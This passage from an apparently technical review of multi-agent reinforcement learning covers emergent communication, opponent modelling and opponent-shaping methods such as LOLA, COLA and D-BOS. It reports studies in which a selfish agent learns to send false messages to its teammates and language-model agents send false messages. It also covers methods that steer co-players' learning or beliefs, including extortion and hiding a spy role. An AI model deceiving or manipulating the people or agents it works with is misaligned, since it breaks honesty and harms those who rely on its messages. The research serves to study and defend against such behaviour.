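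To measure listening, they changed the messages and kept everything else the same. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is essentially the quantity that Jaques and colleagues used as a reward for influential messages, averaged over many situations. It should be zero if the receiver ignores messages, but with four possible messages the published scores have a floor of 1.386. The average score was 1.408, and in 89% of games the score was within 2% of the floor. The agents had little reason to listen, because they could already learn from the payoffs almost everything a message could reveal about the co-player's next action.

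An agent can also use messages without its actions correlating with them. Suppose A always announces its next action truthfully and B chooses the best reply, which depends on that round's payoffs. If the payoffs are random, B's actions show no overall correlation with A's messages, even though B uses every one. Changing A's message while keeping that round's payoffs fixed would reveal its effect on B's action.

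A designer can combine these checks as follows:

1. Train agents from scratch with and without the channel, and compare each agent's return. A higher return with the channel is strong evidence that they use it.
2. Measure how much the messages reveal about the sender's observations and actions. Then train a control group that receives random symbols in place of the real messages. If the control group signals just as much, the signalling is a by-product of training.
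3. Put a trained receiver in a fixed situation, try each possible message, and compare its action probabilities.
4. Let some of these episodes continue after the change, and compare every agent's return. A message may have a delayed effect, and the returns show whether it helps the receiver or only the sender.

Lowe and colleagues advise against simply removing the messages from trained agents. A network may fail when it receives unfamiliar input, even if the original messages contained nothing useful, so a large drop in performance is hard to interpret. A negligible drop is better evidence, because it shows the agents didn't need the messages. Hill and colleagues found such a drop when they replaced messages with zeros.

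### A selfish agent on a cooperative team

A team that has learned to rely on its messages is vulnerable to an agent with other aims. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team to communicate for the good of all its members. They then replaced one member with a selfish agent and trained only that agent, keeping the others' policies fixed. Finally, they let the team resume learning.

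In the coverage task, six agents explored a map, and an agent earned a reward for entering a cell that nobody had visited yet. In a split version, only cells on one side of the map counted. In the path-planning task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without occupying the same cell. The table gives average returns per agent:

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
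| Team with a silent selfish agent | 58.6 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| Team with a selfish agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish agent, silent | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent, sending messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Selfish agent after the team retrained | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Sending messages more than doubled the selfish agent's return in every task. To see what the messages meant, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct what cooperative agents had observed from the messages they sent. Its reconstructions from the selfish agent's messages were false. In the coverage tasks, for instance, the selfish agent misreported which cells it had covered, and its teammates' estimates of the team's coverage became wrong too. The agent wasn't explicitly rewarded for deception, but it learned to mislead its teammates because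 it was competing with them for a limited number of unvisited cells. When the agents worked in physically separate areas and had nothing to compete for, its messages made no difference to anyone's return.

The selfish agent also had an unusually strong learning signal. Its parameters $\theta^n$ followed the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\nabla_{\theta^n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n\Big],$$

where $z$ stands for the agents' observations, $A^n$ is the selfish agent's own advantage, and the sum includes every teammate. The gradient runs through the channel into the teammates' networks, as in DIAL, and shows how to change a message so that teammates act in the selfish agent's favour. An attacker would need a copy of those networks to do the same. One that could see only its own reward might still learn to lie, but probably more slowly.

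Once the team resumed learning, it recovered most of its losses, and the selfish agent ended up with less than it had earned when silent. This doesn't show that retraining solves the problem for good, because Blumenkamp and Prorok left it to later work to study what happens when both sides keep adapting.

When language models train with partners that barely change, as in the social deduction games described earlier, they may also learn persuasive strategies that fail once listeners adapt. Language-model agents also send false messages in Trust-and-Split, a game covered in a later section.

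A team of agents already in use may be unable to retrain. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) proposes a defence for that case and tests it in the coverage task. Each agent models its neighbours from their past actions, so it has evidence about them that doesn't depend on their messages.

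## Learning a model of a co-player

An agent can learn about its co-players from their actions as well as from their messages. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent. Richer predictions need more data:

| What the model predicts | Training target | Data needed |
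|---|---|---|
| The next action | The action the co-player took | Its actions and what it observed before each one |
| Its strategy in the next encounter | What the agent experiences in that encounter | The agent's own records of successive encounters |
| Its goals and beliefs | The object it goes for, or its own estimate of where things are | Episodes from many different agents, plus their true beliefs if the model must report beliefs |
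| How it learns | Its actions as its policy changes | A long record of its actions while it learns |

### How to fit each kind of model

To predict the next action, an agent can fit a policy to the co-player's past moves, as mentioned earlier. This is a maximum-likelihood fit:

$$\hat\theta^j=\arg\max_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a^j_t\mid o^j_t;\theta).$$

Suppose a co-player cooperated in 8 of the 10 rounds that followed mutual cooperation. If the model gives cooperation a probability $p$ in that situation, those rounds contribute $8\ln p+2\ln(1-p)$ to the log-likelihood, which is largest at $p=0.8$. A neural network can be trained by gradient ascent on the same log-likelihood, and can also generalise between similar situations. With little data, the fit is overconfident. Three cooperative moves out of three give $p=1$, which means defection has zero probability under the model. Adding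 one imaginary example of each action lowers the estimate to 0.8.

The formula requires the co-player's observations $o^j$. An agent that can't see them has to use its own observations instead, and will predict poorly when the co-player reacts to something out of the agent's view.

A co-player may also follow a hidden strategy that changes from one encounter to the next. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, represent this strategy as a vector of eight numbers, $z^k$. An encoder network $\mathcal E_\phi$ computes it from $\tau^{k-1}$, the agent's record of states, actions and rewards in the previous encounter. Nobody tells the encoder what the true strategy is. Instead, a second network, the decoder, has to use $z^k$ to predict the states and rewards of the next encounter, and both networks learn together:

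$$\max_{\phi,\psi}\sum_{k\ge2}\sum_{t}\log p_\psi\big(s^k_{t+1},r^k_t\mid s^k_t,a^k_t,z^k\big),\qquad z^k=\mathcal E_\phi(\tau^{k-1}).$$

When a hockey player aims left after the agent has blocked on the right, $z^k$ must contain that fact for the decoder to predict the next encounter's rewards. The agent's policy also takes $z^k$ as input. The method doesn't require a record of the co-player's actions, but it assumes that the co-player's strategy stays fixed during each encounter and can be predicted from the previous one.

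To infer goals and beliefs, a model can learn from many agents what agents tend to want and know. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network called ToMnet for this. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet has three parts:

1. A character network summarises the agent's past episodes, $e_{\text{char}}=\sum_n f(\tau_n)$.
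2. A mental-state network combines this summary with the current episode so far, $e_{\text{mental}}=g(\tau_{\text{now}},e_{\text{char}})$.
3. A prediction network uses both to predict the agent's next action, the object it will take and the places it will visit.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 120 agents in small mazes and tested it on 120 new ones. It inferred from past behavior whether an agent was blind, had sight but no memory, or had both sight and memory. It also separated the agents without memory by whether they followed walls to the left or to the right, a difference the researchers hadn't noticed.

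In another experiment, objects sometimes swapped places while an agent couldn't see them. ToMnet learned to predict that the agent would act on its false belief and head for the old location. The maze agents had also learned to estimate where objects were, and ToMnet could learn to predict these estimates. But ToMnet only watched, with a view of the whole maze, and each maze had a single agent, so these experiments don't show whether such a model helps an agent that has to act. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts the design to infer teammates' intentions in a multi-agent task.

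The richest kind of model predicts how a co-player's policy changes as it learns. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use an encoder that updates its estimate of the co-player's policy at every step. If $q_t$ is the encoder's probability distribution over possible strategies at step $t$, and $\hat z_t$ a strategy drawn from it, training maximises

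$$\mathbb E\sum_t\Big(\log p(a^j_t\mid s_t,\hat z_t)-D_{KL}\big[q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big]\Big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the co-player's actions. The second penalises abrupt changes in the estimate, since learning usually changes a policy gradually.

### Replying to a prediction and influencing the next response

An agent can use a model of a co-player to predict its next action and choose the best reply, without trying to influence the co-player. The agent can also use the model to influence the co-player deliberately, by choosing actions for their effect on how the co-player will behave later.

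Suppose a partner has a good mode and a bad mode, and the agent chooses between two actions:

| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Good mode | Pays 4, partner turns bad | Pays 3, partner stays good |
| Bad mode | Pays 1, partner stays bad | Pays 0, partner turns good |

A greedy agent always picks *a*, which gives the higher immediate reward in either mode. It receives a reward of 4 at most once and then 1 per round, so its long-run average is 1. An agent that plays *a* in the good mode and *b* in the bad mode alternates between rewards of 4 and 0, for an average of 2. An agent that always plays *b* averages 3. The greedy agent gets the lowest average of the three, even if it predicts its partner's mode perfectly, because it ignores how its action affects the next mode.

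An agent that maximises its discounted return chooses *b* in both modes if $\gamma$ is above one third. In the bad mode, playing *a* forever yields $1/(1-\gamma)$ and playing *b* forever yields $3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is higher when $3\gamma>1$. If the partner needs $k$ rounds of *b* to recover instead of one, the condition becomes $3\gamma^k>1$. At $\gamma=0.96$, this holds for $k$ up to 26.

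### Experiments with partners that change

Xie and colleagues tested both uses. In one simulation, an agent had to approach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved a step clockwise if the agent ended the encounter inside the circle, and a step anticlockwise if it ended outside. An agent that maximised its reward in the current encounter reached the target accurately wherever the target moved. An agent that maximised its reward across encounters stopped short or overshot to keep the target near its starting point. It earned more than the first agent, and almost as much as an agent that could see the target.

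They then had one robot arm block air-hockey shots from another, which always aimed away from the previous block. An agent without a model blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, and the full method, LILI, blocked 91%. Blocks on the left earned a bonus. LILI induced the striker to aim left 41% of the time, where the maximum was 50% because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. With an agent that only predicted the striker's aim, the shots were spread evenly over three directions. Influencing the striker raised the average reward from 1.00 to 1.15 per shot. In the other simulated tasks, influence brought no benefit because all of the co-player's strategies were equally good for the agent.

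Learning how a partner changes takes many encounters. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, simplify the problem by encouraging the agent to keep its partner's strategy constant. Their method, SILI, uses an encoder like LILI's and adds a penalty for each change in the predicted strategy:

$$r_{\text{total}}=(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{task}}-\beta\,d(z^k,z^{k-1}).$$

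Here $d$ is the distance between successive strategies. In most of the tasks, the encoder sorts strategies into a few categories, so $d$ is 1 if the category changes and 0 otherwise. This binary distance gave a less noisy reward than continuous distances.

In most of the seven simulated tasks, SILI did about as well as an agent that was told the partner's strategy, and clearly better than LILI. In a driving task, a slower driver cut the agent off unless the agent had passed on the left early enough in the previous encounter. Only SILI learned to avoid all collisions. In another task, a speaker kept its code for naming goals only if the agent made a detour to visit the speaker. SILI learned the detour after about 250 encounters. LILI found it after about 1,250 but then gave it up, because the detour initially lowered its reward.

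However, a stable partner is not necessarily a useful one. In the example with two modes, always playing *a* keeps the partner stable in its bad mode. Moving the partner to the good mode incurs the penalty once, so with a large enough $\beta$ the agent would leave it in the bad mode. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some partners can't be stabilised, and that stabilising is harmless in the long run only if the agent's best strategy is one that it can keep constant. *RILI* (2022) raises another problem with LILI and SILI, which both assume that every partner changes according to the same fixed rule. It encodes a longer history of encounters so that the agent can deal with partners that follow different rules.

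Discounting also limits how long an agent will wait for a co-player to change. Kim and colleagues therefore maximise the average reward over an unlimited time,

$$\rho^i=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=0}^{T}r^i_t,$$

which makes any finite wait worthwhile if it leads to a better permanent outcome. They tested their method, FURTHER, on a repeated game in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option. The agent preferred B, for which it earned 2, while its co-player preferred S. The co-player was a Q-learner that initially expected more from S. FURTHER kept choosing B and earned nothing until the co-player's estimate for S had fallen below its estimate for B. It reached its preferred outcome consistently over 20 runs. LILI often settled for S whatever its discount factor, and its training became unstable as $\gamma$ approached 1.

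FURTHER also won 60.6% of simulated sumo bouts against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC, a method that ignores co-players' learning. These leads are modest, but they show that the approach isn't limited to tiny games. The theory assumes that exploration can always bring the players back from any situation, which is false if a co-player never forgives. In the game with the Q-learner, the agent also gained at its co-player's expense by teaching it to accept its less preferred outcome.

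### Models of co-players in language-model agents

A language-model agent can reason about its co-player without training a separate network, but it may predict its co-player well and respond badly, or the reverse. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it. Many open models they tested predicted their partners well but struggled to adapt, even to partners with very simple policies.

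In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) found almost the opposite with GPT-5.4. It played a repeated hide-and-seek game with two hiding places against programs whose beliefs and action probabilities the researchers could read. Over 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 picked the best action 66.7% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and 96.3% when it received the true belief. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always answering 50% (mean squared error of 0.027 versus 0.013). GPT-5.4 could therefore use a good model but couldn't reliably build one from the history. The two findings may differ because Riemer and colleagues' simple partners were easier to predict than opponents that were modelling GPT-5.4 in return.

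An agent can win more often without having a better model of its opponent. Asking GPT-5.4 to name its opponent's strategy and predict the opponent's next move before acting raised its score as the hider by 9 points per 50-round match, with no clear gain as the seeker. But any forecast above 50%, whether 51% or 99%, leads to the same choice, so the score is a poor measure of forecast accuracy. A designer should measure that accuracy separately.

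Memory appears to be necessary for modelling a co-player, but not sufficient. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had language-model agents play long sessions of poker. Agents with persistent memory learned to predict their opponents and reason about what their opponents thought of them, while those without memory never developed a model of their opponents. But Xie, Zhao and Wilson found that letting GPT-5.4 keep its own notes did not consistently improve its forecasts.

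Training can also teach a model to predict a partner's reasoning. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, alongside a copy of itself. The copy wrote out its reasoning, and the training program took ten of its internal vectors, $z_k$, spread over the text. The agent had to predict these vectors from its own information alone, minimising

$$1-\frac1{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\cos(\hat z_k,z_k).$$

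After training, the agent generates ten such vectors before it reasons and acts, and no longer needs to see the partner's reasoning. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, this raised the average score from 94.7 to 106.7. That is about half the gain from giving the agent its partner's actual intentions, which raised the score to 117.7. An agent trained instead to predict a written summary of the partner's reasoning scored only 97.6. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that vectors can represent several possibilities at once, whereas a sentence commits the agent to one guess.

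The training raised the share of six-party negotiations that ended in a deal from 62% to 71%. The untrained model reached 68% when told to think about its partners, and with 100 negotiations per method, a three-point lead is weak evidence that the training works better than this instruction. The training also requires access to a partner's private reasoning, which designers have for copies of their own model but rarely for other models.

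### How models of co-players fail

A model can lag behind a co-player that changes. Suppose a co-player cooperates for 100 rounds and then always defects. After 20 rounds of defection, a model fitted to the whole record still predicts cooperation with a probability of $100/120$, or 83%. A model that uses only the last ten rounds would have caught up, but its estimates are much noisier, with a standard error of 0.16 if the co-player acts at random, against 0.05 for a window of 100 rounds. Modelling how the co-player changes can help, although FURTHER's penalty on abrupt changes may delay its response to a sudden switch. Errors in a fitted model also affect opponent shaping. LOLA does worse with a fitted model than with the co-player's true parameters, as the next section describes. An alternative is to train a policy with a long memory to infer the co-player's behaviour from context, without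 a separate model.

Several policies may fit the same data. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates will see the same behavior from an unconditional cooperator, a tit-for-tat player and a "grim" player, which defects forever once its co-player defects. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them, but the agent's best response depends on which one it faces. With the payoffs used earlier and $\gamma=0.96$, defecting forever earns 25 more than always cooperating against the unconditional cooperator, and 23 less against the other two.

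The agent could defect once to find out, but this is risky. If it goes straight back to cooperating, it loses only 0.92 in reward against tit-for-tat. Against the grim player it loses at least 23, because the grim player never cooperates again. A designer who controls training can collect such data safely by letting the agent practise against copies or simulated co-players.

A model that correctly predicts a co-player's next action may still fail to predict how the co-player will learn. Xie, Zhao and Wilson constructed internal states of their opponents that gave the same action probability now but led to different updates after the next round. A model that tracks only action probabilities can't distinguish these states.

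When two agents model each other, each prediction depends on the other agent's prediction, in an infinite regress. In practice, designers stop after a few levels, but agents can fail to coordinate if their levels are incompatible. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents choose A or B for 15 rounds. Both agents started with the same choice, and each earned 5 points whenever their choices differed. A level-0 agent chooses the opposite of its partner's last choice, so two of them switch together every round and score nothing. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch and so keeps its own choice, which means two of them also score nothing. A level-0 and a level-1 agent together scored the maximum of 75. A level-0 and a level-2 agent scored zero, so reasoning at a higher level than a partner doesn't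 necessarily help.

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that tracks which level best predicts its partner. It scored between 70 and 75 with partners at any fixed level. But two of these agents scored zero together if both always used the level with the best record. When they chose a level at random, favouring those with better records, they scored 68, probably because the randomness broke the symmetry between them. The choice of level mattered less in a version with three options and more random agents, where more combinations of choices succeeded.

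*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the regress more generally. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule learns to predict correctly if the truth is among the hypotheses it considers, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy when the co-player is also modelling the agent, because the agent's hypotheses must then include agents that have hypotheses about it. The paper points out that opponent-shaping methods often avoid the problem by implicitly assuming that co-players don't do any shaping themselves.

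Their solution is an agent that predicts its own actions together with everyone else's. They prove that an idealised version, which considers every computable world, satisfies the condition, although no real computer could run it exactly. Such an agent also treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it would cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In standard game theory, the rational choice there is to defect.

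Finally, a model may fail with partners unlike those in its training data. ToMnet predicted the behavior of new agents less accurately when they came from a different population than the one it had trained on. Du and colleagues describe an approach that sorts each new teammate into one of several known types and plays the policy prepared for that type. This approach may also fail if the teammate fits none of the types.

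A trained agent may generalise further than expected. Sivakumaran and colleagues trained theirs only with copies of Qwen3-8B, yet when paired with GPT-5.4 in Overcooked, it scored 17.3 points more than the untrained model. But a good model of the partner doesn't guarantee good play. Xie and colleagues' hockey robot was too brittle to play against people when it used the full version of LILI, because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and missed when their shots were less precise than a robot's. A prediction-only version blocked 29 of 40 shots from a human expert, compared with 18 for the robot without a model.

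## Shaping a co-player by differentiating through its learning step

An agent that can predict how a co-player will learn can also calculate how changing its own policy would affect that learning. Foerster and colleagues built this calculation into Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which they describe as the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning designed to steer how other agents learn.

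### From the co-player's next update to a shaping term

Instead of its present return $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, a LOLA agent considers the return it would get after the co-player has taken one naive step of size $\eta$:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2),\qquad \Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

For a small step, this is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^\top\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

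The second term multiplies the co-player's expected movement by what agent 1 gains from movement in that direction. Both factors depend on $\theta^1$, so differentiating gives two additions to the naive gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2}_{\text{anticipate}}+\underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1}_{\text{shape}}.$$

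The labels come from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021). The first addition adjusts agent 1's policy to the update the co-player would make anyway, while the second changes that update. Foerster and colleagues dropped the first, but later versions of LOLA use both.

The mixed second derivative $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how agent 1's policy changes the co-player's gradient. When the agents can't calculate it exactly, they can estimate it from play:

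$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r^2_t\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1(a^1_l\mid h^1_l)\Big)\Big(\sum_{l\le t}\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(a^2_l\mid h^2_l)\Big)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

Here $r^2_t$ is the co-player's reward at step $t$. The estimate credits each reward to the pairs of actions, one from each agent, that came before it.

### When there is something to shape

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ and the co-player with probability $q$. With the payoffs used throughout, their expected rewards are

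$$V^1=-p+2q-2,\qquad V^2=-q+2p-2.$$

The co-player's gradient is $\partial V^2/\partial q=-1$ whatever agent 1 does, so the mixed derivative is zero. LOLA therefore reduces to naive learning, and both agents learn to defect.

Now let the game repeat, and let agent 1 copy the co-player's last move with probability $r$ and otherwise defect. Its long-run cooperation rate is $p=rq$, and the average rewards per round become

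$$V^1=-rq+2q-2,\qquad V^2=-q+2rq-2.$$

Suppose $q=0.5$, $r=0.2$ and $\eta=1$. The naive gradient for $r$ is $-q=-0.5$, because copying a cooperative move lowers agent 1's reward. But agent 1 gains $2-r=1.8$ per unit of extra cooperation from the co-player, and each unit of $r$ raises the co-player's gradient by 2. The shaping term is therefore $1.8\times2\times1=3.6$, so the total gradient is $+3.1$ and agent 1 learns to copy more often. Once $r$ exceeds one half, the co-player's gradient, $-1+2r$, is positive, so even a naive co-player learns to cooperate.

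A step of 1 is unrealistically large, because it would take $q$ from 0.5 to below zero. The shaping term outweighs the naive gradient whenever $\eta$ is above $0.5/3.6$, or about 0.14. With a smaller step, the LOLA agent would learn to copy less. Hutter lets the designer choose $\eta$ separately from the step the co-player actually takes, and a larger value amounts to looking several of the co-player's steps ahead.

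LOLA's objective doesn't include fairness. If $r=0.75$ and the co-player always cooperates, agent 1 gets −0.75 a round and the co-player gets −1.5, but defecting would give the co-player only −2. The next section covers this kind of extortion.

Repeating the game is one way to make agent 1's move depend on the co-player's. Hutter instead let each agent predict the other's move in the current round. To avoid an endless chain of predictions, each agent had to ignore its prediction at least one time in a thousand. LOLA agents then reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while naive learners still defected.

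Hutter's agents did much worse in chicken, where two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. A shaping agent could push its co-player into swerving. When both agents tried this, they sometimes both went straight, the worst outcome for each.

### LOLA's results

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of steady cooperation, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. The reported probability of tit-for-tat play was 81.0% for LOLA and 20.8% for naive learning. The 20.8% figure overstates how reciprocal the naive learners were, because they would have averaged about −1.8 if a fifth of the pairs had cooperated. The naive pairs' mean and standard deviation (0.14) match what one cooperative pair in fifty would produce. With gradients estimated from play, LOLA pairs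 averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat 66.4% of the time.

LOLA also did better than naive learning against a naive learner. It earned −1.28 and its co-player −1.54, while two naive learners in the same experiment earned −1.99 each. An agent that assumed its co-player was using LOLA, and shaped the co-player's LOLA update, earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 it would have earned with ordinary LOLA. Foerster and colleagues concluded that there was no incentive for an arms race, but they tested only gradient-based learners and left open whether a wider search could exploit LOLA.

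In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners took both colours indiscriminately. The share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents used a model fitted to the co-player's actions instead of its true parameters. Many different sets of network weights produce the same behaviour, so the fitted weights can't match the real ones, which adds noise and bias to the shaping term.

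### When both agents shape

LOLA assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game that shows the damage. Two riders face opposite ways on a tandem and push their pedals with forces $x$ and $y$. Written as returns,

$$V^1=-(x+y)^2+2x,\qquad V^2=-(x+y)^2+2y.$$

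The riders need their forces to cancel, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Naive learners stop at $x+y=1$, where their returns add up to 0. Each LOLA rider pushes harder because it expects the other to ease off, which Letcher and colleagues call "arrogant" behavior. With a look-ahead step of 0.1, Hutter's version of LOLA settles at $x+y=1.31$ and a total return of −0.82. Larger steps lower the total return further.

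*COLA* (2022) replaces the false assumption with a consistent one. Each agent's update, $f^1$ or $f^2$, has to be the best response to the update the other will really make:

$$f^1=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+f^2),\qquad f^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1+f^1,\theta^2).$$

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that COLA represents both update functions with a neural network and fits them to such an equation. In the tandem game, the equations have a simple solution, with both updates linear in $x+y$. With a step of 0.1, the riders settle at $x+y=1.17$, for a total of −0.40, so consistency removes about half of the loss. They still push too hard because each now correctly expects the other to partly give way.

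SOS, the method of Letcher and colleagues, instead limits the shaping term. It starts from LookAhead, an older rule that keeps the "anticipate" term and drops the "shape" term. Letcher and colleagues prove that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough to them and takes small enough steps. But LookAhead agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. SOS adds back the shaping term multiplied by a factor $p$ between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step:

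1. If the shaping term points against the LookAhead gradient, $p$ is small enough that the sum still points broadly the same way as LookAhead.
2. When the naive gradient $\xi$ becomes small, $p$ is at most $\|\xi\|^2$, so shaping fades out near the game's own resting points.

SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA and avoided the tandem failure, but the limit can also block useful shaping. In Hutter's example of an ultimatum game, a proposer either splits $10 evenly or keeps $8, and a responder may reject an uneven split, leaving both with nothing. A LOLA responder can learn to reject uneven offers, because this gives the proposer a reason to offer an even split. An SOS responder never learns this, because it has only one parameter, its probability of accepting, and the first condition stops the shaping term from reversing the direction of that parameter's update.

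Stability is also hard to maintain when designers compete. In Hutter's tandem experiments, the choice between SOS and LOLA was a prisoner's dilemma, because two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners but a LOLA learner exploited an SOS learner.

### The same behavior, different parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how a network represents its policy, even when the game and the agents' current behavior stay the same. In the copying example, suppose the co-player learns a parameter $\phi$ and cooperates with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. At $q=0.5$, a small change in $\phi$ changes $q$ by a quarter as much. The shaping term contains this factor twice, so it falls from 3.6 to $3.6/16=0.225$. It no longer outweighs the naive gradient of −0.5, and agent 1 learns to copy less.

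POLA, another 2022 method, was designed to remove this dependence. Its proximal update improves the return while penalising changes in behavior, instead of taking a fixed step in parameter space, so two networks that behave alike should receive equivalent updates. Lee and colleagues point out that POLA still needs the same information about the co-player as LOLA, SOS and COLA.

### Shaping what a co-player believes

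Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, show that LOLA is one case of a more general method. Suppose the co-player has some internal state $m$ that changes according to a differentiable rule $m_{t+1}=U(m_t,\theta^1,\xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ now stands for what the co-player observes. Agent 1's objective $J$ then has the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}J=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta^1}+(\nabla_{\theta^1}m)^\top\nabla_m J.$$

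If $m$ is the co-player's parameters and $U$ is a naive learning step, the second term is LOLA's shaping term. Sane and colleagues take $m$ to be the co-player's belief about agent 1's hidden role, such as whether it is a spy. The rule $U$ is then Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(z)=\frac{\pi^1(a_t\mid o_t,z)\,b_t(z)}{\sum_{z'}\pi^1(a_t\mid o_t,z')\,b_t(z')}.$$

Suppose an observer thinks agent 1 is equally likely to be a spy or loyal. If a spy takes some action with probability 0.6 and a loyal player with probability 0.3, seeing the action raises the belief in a spy to 0.67. If spies took it with probability 0.4 instead, the belief would rise to 0.57. A belief of $b$ changes at a rate of $b(1-b)$ per unit of the log-probability that a spy takes the action. This rate is 0.22 at $b = 0.67$ but only 0.01 at $b = 0.99$, so an agent has little influence on an observer that is almost certain.

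The method, D-BOS, projects the observers' beliefs $k$ steps ahead and adjusts the policy to move them towards beliefs that a critic associates with high returns. The game's rewards determine whether the agent reveals or hides its role. D-BOS needs only first derivatives and a belief with a few entries, but also a good estimate of what observers see. The error in the projected belief can grow in proportion to $k$.

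In Avalon, a game in which two spies try to mislead three loyal players, ordinary policy-gradient agents won 34% of games, and an earlier method that always rewards concealment won 24%. D-BOS won 42% when it used one shared belief for all observers, which is within error of the ordinary agents' result. It won 56% when it modelled each observer's view separately, a clear difference. In a more visual game, its best win rate was 20.5%, compared with 10.1% for ordinary training, but the standard error was 14 points. Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS only against opponents that had trained alongside it, so it may not work as well against others.

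### Advantage Alignment

Simulating a co-player's learning step is expensive for large networks, because it involves second derivatives in the parameters of both agents. LOQA, a method from 2024, assumes instead that the co-player prefers actions with higher expected returns:

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q^2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'}e^{Q^2(s,b')}}.$$

Here $Q^2(s,b)$ is the return the co-player can expect from action $b$. It depends on how agent 1 will respond, so agent 1 can influence the co-player's choice by changing its own policy. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify this idea into a change to the ordinary policy gradient. The derivation has four steps:

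1. If agent 1's parameters affect both agents' action probabilities, its gradient is $\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^tA^1_t\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1_t+\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2_t\big)$. The second part is the shaping part.
2. Assume that $\hat\pi^2$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^2}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly returns affect the co-player's choice. Ignoring the denominator, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\hat\pi^2_t\approx\beta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}Q^2_t$.
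3. Keep only the effect on the co-player's later rewards. By the policy-gradient formula, this effect is a sum of terms $A^2_k\nabla_{\theta^1}\log\pi^1_k$ over later steps $k$, where $A^2_k$ is the co-player's advantage.
4. Regroup the sum so that each of agent 1's actions appears once, multiplied by agent 1's advantages from earlier steps.

The result is a policy gradient in which a modified advantage replaces $A^1_t$:

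$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t.$$

A strict derivation would weight all of agent 1's earlier advantages equally. The published formula instead includes a factor $\gamma^{t-k}$, which gives more recent ones more weight. In their code for the small games, Duque and colleagues use an unweighted sum divided by $1+t$, which they found worked better.

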